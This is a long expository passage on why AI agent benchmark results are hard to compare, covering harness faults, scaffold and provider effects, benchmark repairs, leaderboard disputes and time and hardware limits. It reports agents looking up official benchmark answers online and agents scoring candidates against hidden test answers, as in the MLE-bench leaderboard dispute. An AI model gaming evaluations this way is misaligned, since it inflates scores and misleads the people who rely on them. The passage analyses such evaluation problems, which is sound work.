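Some layers are impossible to pin because an outside company controls them. In that case, it helps to run both methods on the first task, then both on the second, and so on. If the provider changes something halfway through, the change affects both methods about equally. If method A ran in March and method B in May, a change in April would affect only method B.

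### What went wrong in 21,730 attempts

Kapoor and colleagues built HAL's harness to keep the software constant across nine models and nine benchmarks. They spent about $40,000 on 21,730 task attempts. A scaffold only has to provide one Python function that takes tasks and returns answers. The harness runs that function on the user's machine, in a container or on hundreds of virtual machines, and logs every model call. It also keeps the benchmark's software separate from the agent's, since the two may need different versions of the same library.

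This didn't stop the models from changing. On the day DeepSeek released R1-0528, the hosting company Together AI started serving it under the same name as the original R1. Anyone who used that name to test one scaffold before that day and another afterwards was testing them on different models. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many hosts, could by default send one call to an FP4 copy of a model and the next to an FP8 copy. Both copies use *quantisation*, which saves memory by storing a model's weights with fewer bits. A 4-bit number has at most 16 possible values and an 8-bit number has at most 256, so the FP4 copy is less precise. An agent makes many calls per question, so even a single GAIA attempt could mix the two.

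Other changes were easier to notice. When OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, it dropped support for a setting that makes a model stop writing at a given phrase, which broke many scaffolds that relied on it. Developers had to edit their scaffolds before testing the new models, so a table with both old and new models may contain results from two versions of the same scaffold. LiteLLM, a library that gives many providers' models a common interface, identified reasoning models by checking for the names of OpenAI's o-series. GPT-5's name didn't match, so at first the library couldn't pass on a reasoning setting for it.

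Reasoning settings are hard to match even when the software works. According to the *GAIA Benchmark* page, "low", "medium" and "high" stand for 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 thinking tokens for reasoning models from companies other than OpenAI. OpenAI doesn't publish what its own levels mean. So when Claude and o4-mini both run at "high", nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether they had similar token allowances.

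Some infrastructure failures look like wrong answers. If a provider refuses a call because the team has exceeded its rate limit, and the scaffold neither retries nor reports the error, the harness scores the task as a failure. An agent's accuracy can then depend on how many tests the team was running at once. On CORE-Bench, where agents try to reproduce the results of published papers from their code, agents hit a barrier, such as a package that wouldn't install, in 40% of failed attempts and 11% of successful ones. The barriers probably caused some of those failures, but papers that are hard to reproduce for other reasons may also have more barriers.

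The most serious fault was in TAU-bench, a test of customer-service agents. Kapoor and colleagues used the scaffold from the benchmark's official code, which shows the model worked examples before it starts. The file of examples included tasks from the test itself. The team had spent about $1,000 by the time it found the leak by having a language model search the logs, and it threw out every result from that scaffold. Pinning the version wouldn't have helped, since the leak was in the official version and finding it required checking what the agent was shown.

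### Nine models in two scaffolds

A ranking of models in one scaffold may not hold in another, and HAL's full GAIA results show how large the effect can be. Nine model settings ran in both the HAL Generalist Agent and Open Deep Research, a research agent from Hugging Face. The generalist scaffold allows up to 200 steps, replans every four steps and provides web search, a browser, Python, a command line, file tools and a vision model. Each score below comes from one run on the 165 validation questions.

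| Model | HAL Generalist Agent | Open Deep Research | Generalist's lead, in questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, high effort | 64.2% | 35.8% | +47 |
| o4-mini, low effort | 58.2% | 47.9% | +17 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56.4% | 37.0% | +32 |
| o4-mini, high effort | 54.5% | 55.8% | −2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.7% | 50.3% | −1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 36.4% | 28.5% | +13 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 32.7% | 19.4% | +22 |
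| DeepSeek R1 | 30.3% | 24.9% | +9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30.3% | 57.6% | −45 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat Claude Opus 4 by 26 points in the generalist scaffold and lost to it by 21 points in Open Deep Research. Run-to-run noise on GAIA is far too small to explain the reversal. The rank correlation between scores in the two scaffolds is only about 0.14, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

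The Opus 4 result in the generalist scaffold looks suspicious, though. The same model with high reasoning effort scored 64.8% there, the best GAIA result in the paper. High effort added 57 correct answers for Opus and only 13 for Sonnet. Perhaps Opus needs the extra thinking in this scaffold, but a technical fault such as unreported rate-limit errors could produce the same pattern. A second run would help show which explanation is right.

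Leaving Opus 4 out raises the rank correlation to about 0.55, but clear reversals remain. GPT-4.1 got 11 fewer questions right than Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one scaffold and 22 more in the other. These results don't show which part of the scaffold is responsible, because prompts, tools and control logic all changed together.

Results on Online Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on live websites, follow a more regular pattern. All four Claude settings that ran in both scaffolds scored 3 to 10 points higher with Browser-Use than with SeeAct. OpenAI's four reasoning settings scored 10 to 13 points higher with SeeAct. Kapoor and colleagues describe this as a split between Claude and OpenAI models, but OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 6 points higher with Browser-Use, so the model's developer doesn't fully explain the difference.

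Scaffolds also affect scores on coding benchmarks. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that when the research group Epoch AI ran tests on SWE-bench Verified, switching scaffolds changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. The choice of inference provider caused the largest differences in scores.

A scaffold can also score badly just because it is slow. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. The model scored about 20 points higher with OpenAI's Codex scaffold than with the benchmark's own Terminus-2, but most of the gap closed when both scaffolds had much more time.

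### Separating the research strategy from the software around it

Agents for machine-learning research usually come with their own code editor and experiment runner. If one agent beats another, it may be better at choosing experiments, or its editor may just write fewer broken programs. Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations in *FML-bench*. Six agents kept their own prompts, memory and rules for deciding what to try next, but shared the same editor, experiment runner and display of results. The editor makes one model call per edit and has no other features. All six used GPT-5.4 and the same type of GPU.

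The benchmark has 18 tasks. In each, the agent gets a working method from public research code and tries to improve it in 100 steps, where a step is one run of the validation command. The agent never sees the test data. At the end, the harness takes the program with the best validation score and tests it once. The score is:

improvement = max(0, (agent's result − original result) / |best possible − worst possible|)

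Raising accuracy from 80% to 85% counts as 0.05, and lowering it counts as zero. Each agent ran three times on each task.

| Agent | How it searches | Mean improvement |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist v2 | Expands the most promising branch of a tree of programs | 0.193 |
| Autoresearch | Keeps a change only if the validation score improves | 0.192 |
| AIDE | Alternates between improving its best program and debugging failed ones | 0.178 |
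| OpenEvolve | Evolves a population of programs | 0.151 |
| The AI Scientist v1 | Lists ideas at the start and tries each separately | 0.132 |
| AIRA | Uses Monte Carlo tree search, which balances promising branches against untested ones | 0.132 |

With the same editor and runner, the simplest strategy did as well as the most elaborate one. Zou and colleagues place both strategies well above the other four, but their data don't really support placing AIDE that far below them. If the spreads they report for each task are standard deviations, the top three means each have a standard error of about 0.01, and AIDE is only 0.015 behind. The bottom two agents are clearly worse than the top two on these tasks.

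Zou and colleagues suggest that the simple strategy works well when many small changes help, and gets stuck when few do. To test this, they built AdaptiveSearch, which starts like Autoresearch and branches out once progress stops. It scored 0.208, also only 0.015 above the best of the original six. They designed it after seeing results on the same 18 tasks, so it needs to be tested on new ones.

Switching to a shared editor may hurt an agent built around a strong debugger more than an agent that never had one, and Zou and colleagues acknowledge that their setup may underestimate the complete agents. The setup also does not hold token use constant, which ranged from 0.93 million tokens per run for OpenEvolve to 2.29 million for The AI Scientist v1. *FML-bench* provides good evidence about which strategy works best with a plain editor, but weak evidence about which complete agent to install.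 Repeating the comparison with a second, more capable editor would show whether the ranking of strategies depends on the editor, as the ranking of models on GAIA depends on the scaffold.

### Baselines copied from a leaderboard

Many MLE-bench papers run only their own agent and copy the other results from the leaderboard. Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2026) did this in *Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Agentic Science* for ML-Master 2.0, which won medals in 56.44% of attempts. They say they did so because of the expense, which is understandable because running all ten baseline systems in their table three times for 24 hours on each of 75 competitions could take 54,000 machine-hours.

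We can't tell from the copied numbers how much the new scaffold contributed. ML-Master 2.0 scored 27 points higher than the first ML-Master, which scored 29.33%. The paper's main idea is a new way of managing the agent's memory, but the model also changed from DeepSeek-R1 to DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the time per competition doubled from 12 to 24 hours, and ML-Master 2.0 started with strategies distilled from 407 other Kaggle competitions.

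A newer model alone can raise a score a lot. On the same leaderboard, R&D-Agent scored 22.4% with o1-preview in 24 hours and 35.1% with GPT-5 in 12 hours. The second entry came four months later, so the scaffold may have changed as well.

Zhu and colleagues did run a matched comparison on MLE-bench Lite, removing parts of ML-Master 2.0 and leaving everything else unchanged. The full agent won medals in 16 of 22 competitions. Without the summaries it writes after each phase of work it won 13, and without the stored strategies it won 12. That is only about one more than the first ML-Master, which averaged 10.7 medals on Lite with an older model and half the time. Each of these variants ran once, and a single Lite run can easily be off by a medal or two. These results make it doubtful that the memory design explains most of the 27 points, but they don't show how much it does explain.

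Copying results also carries over faults from the original runs. Leeroo, the best baseline in the table, has a medal rate of 50.7% and a valid submission rate of 50.7%, so every valid submission won a medal. The two rates probably match because Leeroo's missing runs were filled in with failing scores. ML-Master 2.0's lead of 5.7 points may therefore partly reflect those missing runs.

An experiment using much less compute would have answered the main question. The first ML-Master's code is public, and running it three times on Lite with the new model and a 24-hour limit would take at most 1,584 machine-hours. A single run with the original model and time limit would also show whether the new setup roughly reproduces the published score. The remaining baselines could stay in the table as background, with their models and time limits listed.

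### When the benchmark itself changes

Even a perfectly reproduced baseline is comparable only if both agents were run on the same version of the benchmark. OpenAI lists known faults in 11 of MLE-bench's 75 competitions, five of which are in Lite. In four of the 11, the files available to the agent reveal test answers or make a near-perfect score trivial. In three others, the top human score is barely better than the median, so tiny score differences decide medals. The rest have data problems, such as missing molecules in a chemistry task.

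OpenAI has postponed repairing the faulty tasks until a second version of MLE-bench, because changing them now would invalidate the results already on the leaderboard. Until then, entrants have to include the faulty competitions in their scores. This keeps the test the same for everyone, but an agent that finds the leaked answers gains an advantage over one that doesn't. The four leaky competitions are worth up to 5.3 points, more than the 4.9-point gap between MLEvolve and ML-Master 2.0. One of them is Random Acts of Pizza, which Zhu and colleagues use as their example of a long run that ends in a medal. Nothing in the example indicates that the agent used the leaked field, but a competition without a leak would have been more convincing.

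Terminal-Bench's maintainers decided to repair its faulty tasks. Buchanan and colleagues found faults in 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0, even though the tasks had gone through human review and attempts to exploit them before release. In 16 tasks, the instructions and the tests disagreed. Twelve had broken because a package, web page or online service had changed, and eight had problems with the environment, such as too little memory. Some tasks had more than one fault. Online changes can also break GAIA questions, since many depend on live websites.

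The repairs, released as version 2.1, changed the pass rates on some tasks substantially. On a task where the agent writes a single file that works as both C and Python, the average pass rate rose from 5% to 80% once the tests accepted more valid solutions. On another, the pass rate fell from 53% to 37% after the repairs fixed a broken setup that had let wrong answers pass.

Across 19 agents, overall scores rose by up to 12 points from version 2.0 to version 2.1, so a score of 60% on version 2.1 may be no better than 50% on version 2.0. The ranking barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.958 and no agent moving more than three places. A large lead on one version will therefore probably hold on the other, but a small lead is less likely to. Claude Opus 4.6 in the Claude Code scaffold, for example, climbed three places. The two weakest agents scored slightly lower after the repairs, which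 were mostly to hard tasks that weak agents rarely solve.

Two teams can also repair the same fault differently. Z.ai had already released a corrected copy, Terminal-Bench 2.0 Verified. Where instructions and tests disagreed, Z.ai rewrote the instructions to state what the tests check, which gives the agent part of the solution. Version 2.1 more often changed the tests to accept any correct solution. Z.ai also changed the container images, for example by installing a small utility whose absence had crashed Claude Code. By its account, the environment fixes alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%. A result labelled "Terminal-Bench 2" could come from the original 2.0, Z.ai's copy or version 2.1.

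Terminal-Bench now has three-part version numbers that tell users what to do with old results:

| Part that changes | What the maintainers changed | What to do with old results |
|---|---|---|
| First (*x*.0.0) | Tasks, prompts, data, tools or resources available to the agent | Rerun the agents |
| Second (4.*y*.0) | Tests or graders | Regrade the saved outputs |
| Third (4.0.*z*) | Documentation, unreliable reference solutions, or dependencies that needed pinning | Reuse the results |

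Version 4.0 removed eight tasks, fixed 19 and gave every task an eight-hour limit, so agents must be rerun on it. Under this rule, the 2.1 repairs would also have needed a new major version number, because they changed instructions and memory limits. Regrading is far cheaper than rerunning, but only possible if the team kept the agents' final outputs.

Under the rule, most of the repairs to MLE-bench would require new runs, because deleting leaked files or rebuilding a test set changes what the agent has to work with. Dropping a competition is easier because it doesn't affect an agent's results on the others, though Terminal-Bench's maintainers treat removing tasks as a reason to rerun. Grading reports are available for every entry on the MLE-bench leaderboard, so anyone can already recalculate the medal rates without the four leaky competitions and check whether a leading agent is still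 ahead.

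## What the agent may look up: the web, stored knowledge and the grader

Two agents that run the same software and make the same number of tool calls can still face different tests if one can reach information that the other can't. On GAIA, what an agent can find depends on the search service and on what is online that day. On MLE-bench, it depends on whether the agent can search the web, whether it starts with notes from other competitions, and whether anything reveals how it is doing on the hidden test data.

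### The web changes between runs

GAIA's stored answer to the *H. pylori* question is 90, the enrollment figure in the trial's registry entry. If the sponsor edited that figure, an agent that read the page correctly would be marked wrong. If one search service lists the entry first and another puts it on the second page of results, an agent using the second service may run out of calls before finding it.

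Tools also become unavailable. Wang and colleagues collected 1,166 tool servers (programs that offer tools to a model through a common protocol) for MCP-Flow, but only 356 produced valid responses. Their GAIA test relied on outside services too, using Serper for Google results and Jina and Firecrawl for reading pages. Besides its gain with GPT-4o, MCP-Flow answered 11 more of the 103 questions correctly with the small model Qwen3-4B and two more with Claude 4 Sonnet. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to filtering out servers that didn't work, so some of it may come from a better list of tools, which the baseline agent could also have used.

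In a fair comparison, both agents use the same search service and page reader, and the runs alternate between the agents task by task, as with other outside services. Researchers can use dated logs of the search results to tell whether a wrong answer came from the agent or from a page that had changed.

### Answers posted online

An agent with web access can sometimes find the benchmark's own answers. Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases on AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, where an agent found the official answer in the dataset on Hugging Face or in a paper on arXiv. They used the same kind of log search that exposed the TAU-bench leak and checked a sample of the flagged logs by hand.

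That log analysis didn't cover GAIA, so the eight cases are weak evidence of how often this happens there. But an agent could clearly look up GAIA answers, because the validation answers are public and the GAIA paper includes several worked examples. Five looked-up answers in one run would add 3 points, about as much as many published improvements.

Some teams use keyword filters, which discard search results that mention the benchmark or come from a site that hosts its answers. Gaia is also the name of a European space telescope, so a filter on that word would hide astronomy pages that an agent might need. Blocking arXiv would be worse, since some GAIA questions ask about papers there. Keyword filters would also miss a copy of the answers that doesn't mention GAIA. Matching the wording of the questions would catch more copies and block fewer useful pages.

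A team has to apply the filter it chooses to every agent in the comparison. It should also search the logs afterwards for looked-up answers and report the score with any it finds counted as wrong.

### Live search or a frozen collection

A frozen collection of pages removes most of these problems. Every agent searches the same documents, a run repeated a year later uses the same text, and the developers can delete pages that contain the answers. BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark from 2025, has 830 difficult research questions and a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. Because the documents don't change, its developers could measure the effect of the search tool separately. GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions with a keyword-based search tool and 70.1% with a neural one, while making fewer searches. On the live web, a reader could have mistaken that 14-point gap for a difference between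 two agents.

A frozen collection of web pages tests less of what GAIA set out to test. Agents don't have to deal with broken pages, pop-ups or forms, and the collection may have less clutter than the web, which makes searching easier. The developers must also make sure that it contains the evidence for every question. Frozen pages are better for comparing models or scaffolds, but a buyer who wants to know how a product copes with today's web needs a live test.

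Simply recording one agent's searches and replaying them for the next doesn't work well, because a new agent will type queries that nobody recorded.

### What an MLE-bench agent may know in advance

Many MLE-bench agents use knowledge from outside the competition's files. Issue 138, a complaint posted on the benchmark's GitHub page in March 2026, lists 15 of the 28 entries on the main leaderboard as doing so. Some of these agents search the web during the run. They might be reading a library's documentation, which is ordinary engineering, or finding the winning solution to the same competition, which Chan and colleagues forbid. Readers can't tell which one happened from a column marked "internet access: yes".

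Other agents start with stored notes. ML-Master 2.0, from Zhu and colleagues, keeps a library of lessons from earlier competitions, such as model templates, data-cleaning steps and good starting values for settings. A language model writes a short description of each past task, and the software turns it into a list of numbers (an *embedding*), with similar tasks getting similar lists. Before a new competition, the agent retrieves the notes whose embeddings are closest to the new task's. Without these notes, it won fewer medals in the Lite test described in the previous section.

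Human competitors also learn from past competitions, so stored notes are reasonable in a complete product. But they make it harder to judge the scaffold unless the one it is compared with gets the same notes. It is less clear whether notes from a very similar competition should be allowed. Two of the Lite competitions come from Kaggle's monthly Tabular Playground Series, and notes from another month might come close to a solution.

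A model's memory of its training data is the hardest source to control, because cutting off the internet doesn't remove it. Cobra Agent, submitted by the company Dalpha, won medals on AI4Code, a competition to put the shuffled text cells of a programming notebook back in order. In the discussion of BenMyoung's submission, *Add DALPHA MLE-Bench Results*, the user pjwb-hue noted that Cobra Agent scored between 0.855 and 0.861. The bronze threshold was 0.853, and no other agent had scored above 0.836. The published code also shared six design choices with the solution that won the original competition in 2022. The user acknowledged that a model trained on public Kaggle material could plausibly reproduce that solution without looking anything up.

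The same discussion shows that "no internet" can be ambiguous. Dalpha's website described the agent's sandbox as having no network access, but BenMyoung mentioned that the agent downloaded a pretrained model during the run. Dalpha explained that it had meant no web search, and changed the wording.

### How the test score gets into the result

MLE-bench doesn't show an agent its test score, so the agent has to judge its programs on validation data that it sets aside from the training data. If it could see test scores, its final result would be too high even if it never saw the answers.

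Suppose an agent writes ten image classifiers, each of which would correctly label 80% of an endless supply of new images. The test set has 1,000 images.

1. Some classifiers happen to suit these particular images better than others. By the binomial formula, the standard deviation of each test score is 1.3 points, so the ten scores might range from 78% to 82%.
2. An agent that can't see these scores picks the classifier with the best validation score. Any luck with the validation images doesn't carry over to the test images, so the expected test score is 80%.
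3. An agent that can see the test scores picks the highest. The best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected result is about 82%.
4. On new images, the chosen classifier still gets 80%. The extra two points came entirely from the choice.

If the bronze threshold is 81%, a single classifier reaches it about one time in five, while the best of ten reaches it about nine times in ten. Real programs tend to fail on the same images, which reduces the gain from picking the best. If their scores have a correlation of 0.75, the inflation in the best score falls from two points to one.

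Real programs differ in quality, and seeing the test score also helps an agent choose between them because it exposes those that only looked good on validation data. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (2026) found that the solution with the better validation score also had the better test score only 72.2% of the time. An engineer with a real problem has no test score to catch the other cases.

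Hambardzumyan and colleagues report that, in experiments by Toledo and colleagues, choosing the final submission by test score instead of validation score raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points. On the full MLE-bench, that would be 7 to 10 more medals.

Those experiments used the test score only once, at the end. An agent that sees it after every attempt can also base its next programs on programs that scored well by luck. In an experiment in *cua-speedrun*, a coding agent had to find a way of choosing 32 tasks out of 107 so that a model's results on those 32 would predict its score on all of them. The agent had results from six models and, after each attempt, saw its average prediction error on them. Over 34 candidate methods, that error fell from 2.43 points to 0.01. On a seventh model, which the agent never saw, the error rose from 3.90 to 4.00.

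Feedback doesn't always do this much damage. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) cites earlier work in which researchers built new test sets for heavily used benchmarks. Accuracy dropped on the new sets, but most improvements made on the old ones carried over. In the paper's own, harsher tests, agents that could see individual validation examples and whose prompts pushed them hard to maximise the score found tricks that stopped working without access to those examples.

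An agent can overfit its validation data in the same way, so a low-scoring final submission doesn't always mean that the agent failed to write a good program. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) tries a remedy: the harness sets aside validation data using MLE-bench's own preparation scripts, hides it from the agent, and uses it to score all candidates the same way. Otherwise, each candidate may use a different validation method, and the one whose method inflates its score the most can win. The experiment was too small to show whether this remedy helps.

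### The dispute over the MLE-bench leaderboard

In *Add LoongFlow MLE-Bench Results (Open Source)*, hundredwz (2026) submitted three runs of the LoongFlow agent, along with its code, in February. Another user, AtrixTang, read the code and objected that the agent graded each attempt against the real test answers and used the score to guide an evolutionary search. AtrixTang called this data leakage and asked for a separate "Oracle / Skyline" track. A third user, JunnHuo, pointed out that nobody could check entries that had no public code. The maintainer, joe-needham, replied that teams didn't have to publish their code or full methods, though the leaderboard showed whether code was available. joe-needham accepted the LoongFlow entry on 20 February.

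The maintainers later moved LoongFlow to a separate table of additional submissions, together with Disarray, whose developers had themselves reported using test-set feedback.

Issue 138 followed in the second half of March. Its author argued that two other agents used test feedback but had stayed on the main leaderboard:

- **Famou-Agent** held three entries, including first place with 64.44%. According to the issue, its public code converted each candidate's test score to a number between 0 and 1, added 1 for a bronze medal, 2 for silver or 3 for gold, and used the total to guide the search. The author found no code that scored candidates on validation data.
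- **Leeroo**, at 50.67%, graded every valid submission on the test set and stopped at the first medal. Its developers describe this rule in their paper.

The issue's author concluded that the policy punished developers for being honest. Disarray's developers had published no code, so nobody could have caught them, and they lost their place because they reported what they did. By the author's count, only 15 of the 28 main entries had published enough code for others to check. The author also listed large differences in hardware and running time, and argued that nobody had shown that test feedback mattered more than these. The author wanted to return to a single leaderboard, with columns for hardware, outside knowledge and test feedback.

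In an earlier statement quoted in the issue, the Famou-Agent team said its feedback came "solely from an independently partitioned validation set". According to the issue, the team's repository was emptied on 15 March, although copies of the code survive. BenMyoung later pointed out that the first-place entry, Famou-Agent 2.0, linked to the first version's code. The code is therefore strong evidence about the original agent but weaker evidence about Famou-Agent 2.0.

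For the medal rate, Leeroo's rule is closer to a search guided by test scores than the issue suggests. A run that stops at its first medal succeeds if any of its candidates reaches the threshold, and picking the best of the same candidates by test score would succeed in the same cases. LoongFlow's method goes further only because it also uses the scores to guide which candidates it writes next.

The argument about hardware is also weaker than it seems. The gain of 9 to 13 points from choosing by test score is larger than the 8.4 points between first and eighth place on the main leaderboard at the time. A label would tell readers that an entry had this advantage, but they couldn't subtract it from the score. A separate table is better if the maintainers can check who belongs in it. The issue is right on that point, because a rule that affects only teams that admit choosing by test score encourages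 the others to stay quiet.

Cobra Agent's submission showed how hard it can be to check whether an agent used test-set feedback. Dalpha's *Cobra Agent* states that the agent chooses submissions without feedback from the hidden test set. But the user snl3576 noticed that its validity check ran the full grading command, which returns the score and medal thresholds, instead of the official check that hides them. BenMyoung replied that the tool passed only "valid" or "invalid" to the agent, which called it five times or fewer in some runs and more than 20 times in others. The published wrapper supports this, but some of the code it relies on is private. BenMyoung also said that the logged output had been useful for debugging early in development. If that output included test scores, the developers may have seen them while building the agent, even if the agent never did.

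On 24 April, the maintainers paused new submissions while they prepared a new process. In May, warlockee (2026) submitted a single run anyway in *Add Orze MLE-bench Lite results (90.91%, #1 on Lite)*, with a signed statement that the agent had received no signals from the test set. The statement doesn't address the choice of competitions. The 22 in the submission include Spaceship Titanic, which isn't part of Lite, in place of Lite's New York taxi competition. Orze won gold on Spaceship Titanic and no medal on the taxi competition, so its score on the official list would be 19 out of 22, or 86.4%.

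Both submissions were still open in June, and Dalpha was waiting for the new criteria. The maintainers also plan to archive the current leaderboard and replace it once they repair the faulty competitions.

In August, *ScienceFlow* still compared its results with the old scores on the public leaderboard, while *Praxist* compared only agents that its own team had run with the same grader and hardware. *Praxist*'s approach costs more, but it gives the team the logs it needs to check what each agent could see.

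## Time limits and the hardware behind them

Two agents with the same model, tools and information can get different scores if one has more time or a faster machine. A *wall-clock limit* caps elapsed real time, however much the agent or its machine does in that time. MLE-bench's default limit is 24 hours per competition, while teams running GAIA choose their own.

### What fills 24 hours

The time limit on MLE-bench includes the time an agent spends generating text, running programs to prepare data, training models on a GPU, and waiting for a busy server or a free GPU. Generating text can be a small part of the total. Chan and colleagues counted an average of 15.0 million output tokens when o1-preview attempted all 75 competitions once, or 200,000 per competition. At 50 tokens per second, generating 200,000 tokens would take about 67 minutes.

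The amount of work an agent can do in an hour therefore depends on the whole setup. Suppose one experiment takes 10 minutes for model responses, 10 for data preparation and 40 for training.

| Setup | Minutes per experiment | Experiments in 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 60 | 24 |
| GPU three times as fast | 33 | 43 |
| Model responses twice as slow | 70 | 20 |
| Rate limits add 20 minutes of waiting | 80 | 18 |

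With a GPU three times as fast, this agent runs just 1.8 times as many experiments, because the GPU speeds up only the training. Rate limits reduce its experiments by a quarter, even though the agent and its machine are unchanged.

Real agents also leave much of their hardware idle. *ScienceFlow* reports that its computing devices were 27.5% busy on average in records from 54 competitions, even though a controller decides when to start, watch and stop each job. The controller seems to help, since removing it lowered the medal rate on MLE-bench Lite from 80.3% to 69.7%, with three runs of each version.

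Running several jobs at once could use the idle time, but the jobs have to be coordinated. Hambardzumyan and colleagues built the AIRA2 harness to do this for the agent. It sends experiments to a pool of GPUs without waiting for earlier ones to finish, and they report that the number of experiments grows in proportion to the number of GPUs. *ResearchGym* (2026), a benchmark of AI research tasks, left the coordination to the agents by giving them a tool to launch and monitor parallel training jobs. The agents spent their time debugging the coordination and did worse than when they ran one job at a time. In one attempt at an image-and-text retrieval task, the agent produced only the results of a quick trial, which were close to random.

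Several agents can also interfere with each other on a shared machine. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, one agent with an A100 GPU to itself won medals in 55.7% of attempts at 14 competitions. Three independent copies on the same machine reached 52.4%, counting only the submission with the best validation score. When the copies could also send each other messages, the rate fell to 33.3%.

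In 2024, Chan and colleagues told agents to keep improving their scores for the full 24 hours, but the MLAB and OpenHands scaffolds often ended their runs early, sometimes within minutes. Agents also ended some runs by overloading the machine's memory or disk, and they rarely considered how long their programs would take. Newer setups address some of these problems. For example, Malena, the agent with a GPU to itself in the comparison above, can check how much time is left, and its harness prompts it to continue whenever it stops.

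The speed of a hosted model is hard to hold constant because the provider controls it. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* mentions that pass rates rose and fell with the time of day, probably because responses were slower at busy times. Anthropic didn't measure this effect, but it recommends running tests at several times of day and on several days.

Researchers can avoid the problem by running open models on their own hardware, as Malena's team did. With a hosted model, they can exclude outages from the time they count. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) does this on its simulated phone. The simulation pauses while the model responds, then moves its clock forward by the time the response took to generate, so an outage or a rate limit doesn't use up the agent's time. An MLE-bench harness can't pause a training job in the same way, but it can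 record how long the agent spent waiting for refused requests and extend the limit by that amount.

### What happens at the limit

Benchmarks differ in how they treat an agent that is still working at the deadline. MLE-bench grades the submission file that the agent leaves behind. An agent that saved a good file in hour 3 and is still training another model in hour 24 can win a medal with the earlier file.

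*TML-Bench* (2026) is stricter. It tests agents on tabular data with limits of 4, 10 and 20 minutes. If an agent overruns by more than a small grace period, the harness records a timeout even if a submission file exists. The clock covers only the agent's own work, so slow grading can't cause a timeout.

GAIA scores only the final answer, so an unfinished search earns no credit. A scaffold that prompts the model for its best guess a minute before the deadline will probably score higher than one that stops without an answer. A paper that reports a time limit should therefore also state whether the agent was told the limit, whether it was warned before time ran out, and how the harness handled unfinished work.

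### More hours on MLE-bench

Giving an agent more time usually raises its MLE-bench score, but the size of the gain varies widely. The table shows each gain as an average per doubling of the time limit.

| Agent | Shorter limit | Longer limit | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with AIDE (2024) | 8.7% in 24 hours | 11.8% in 100 hours | 1.5 points |
| PiEvolve | 52.0% in 12 hours | 61.3% in 24 hours | 9.3 points |
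| Pro² Agent | 70.7% in 24 hours | 76.0% in 48 hours | 5.3 points |
| AIRA2 | 81.5% in 24 hours | 83.1% in 72 hours | 1.0 point |

The AIRA2 figures are average percentiles on the human leaderboards of 30 competitions. The others are medal rates on all 75.

Chan and colleagues also raised the maximum number of candidate programs from 500 to 5,000 in the GPT-4o experiment, so the extra hours may not explain the whole gain. The agent won many of its medals in the first couple of hours and the rest more slowly.

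The best evidence that time matters for a recent agent comes from PiEvolve's two leaderboard entries, which have the same date, models and hardware, and three runs each. The entry with more time scored 9.3 points higher (standard error 1.1). Most of the gain came from the medium-complexity competitions, where the medal rate rose from 45.6% to 58.8%. Both entries count missing runs as failures, so some of the gap could be because one entry had more missing runs than the other.

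The evidence for Pro² Agent is weaker because Chen and colleagues ran it only once at each limit. If its scores vary as much as those of the o3 agent that Toledo and colleagues ran 20 times, the 5.3-point gain from the extra day has a standard error of 5.2 points, so the true gain may be as large as ten points or as small as zero.

MLEvolve and PiEvolve both scored 61.3% with the same main model, but MLEvolve needed only 12 hours. A leaderboard without a time column would hide differences like this.

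ScienceFlow's records show when the medals arrive during a run. By hour 4, it had won a medal in 35 of the 75 competitions in at least one of its three runs, and by the end this had risen to 54. These are best-of-three counts, so they are higher than the average of 52.7 medals per run. *ScienceFlow* also lists the average time to the first medal for each of the 54 competitions, which gives this timeline:

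| Hours elapsed | Competitions whose average first medal had arrived |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 |
| 4 | 33 |
| 8 | 43 |
| 12 | 49 |
| 22 | 50 |
| 24 | 54 |

(The count at 4 hours is 33 and not 35 because it uses average times, not the fastest run.)

Progress nearly stopped between hours 12 and 22, but four competitions then got their first medal in the last two hours. One was the Statoil iceberg challenge from the first section, where the first medal came after an average of 23.4 hours. ScienceFlow keeps track of its remaining time and may leave its largest combinations of models until the end. If so, it might have finished earlier under a 22-hour limit and still won some of these medals.

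### Converting hours into GPU work

Entries on the MLE-bench leaderboard range from 12 to 36 hours and from one V100 GPU to two H100s, so two entries with the same time limit may have done very different amounts of computing. A rough conversion is:

GPU work = hours × number of GPUs × speed of each GPU

Most model training uses 16-bit arithmetic, which an A100 performs about 2.5 times as fast as a V100 at peak speed, and an H100 about three times as fast as an A100. A 12-hour run on one V100 therefore comes to 12 × 1 × 0.4 = 4.8 A100-hours, and a 24-hour run on two H100s comes to 24 × 2 × 3 = 144 A100-hours. The second run allows about 30 times as much GPU work in twice the time.

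| Agent | Time limit | GPUs | A100-hours | Medal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R&D-Agent with GPT-5 | 12 hours | one V100 | 5 | 35.1% |
| Neo | 36 hours | one A100 | 36 | 34.2% |
| PiEvolve | 24 hours | one H100 | 72 | 61.3% |
| MARS+ | 24 hours | two H100s | 144 | 62.7% |

Neo had three times as many hours as R&D-Agent and about seven times as much GPU compute, but scored slightly lower. These agents use different models and scaffolds, so the table can't show how much the hardware contributed to their scores.

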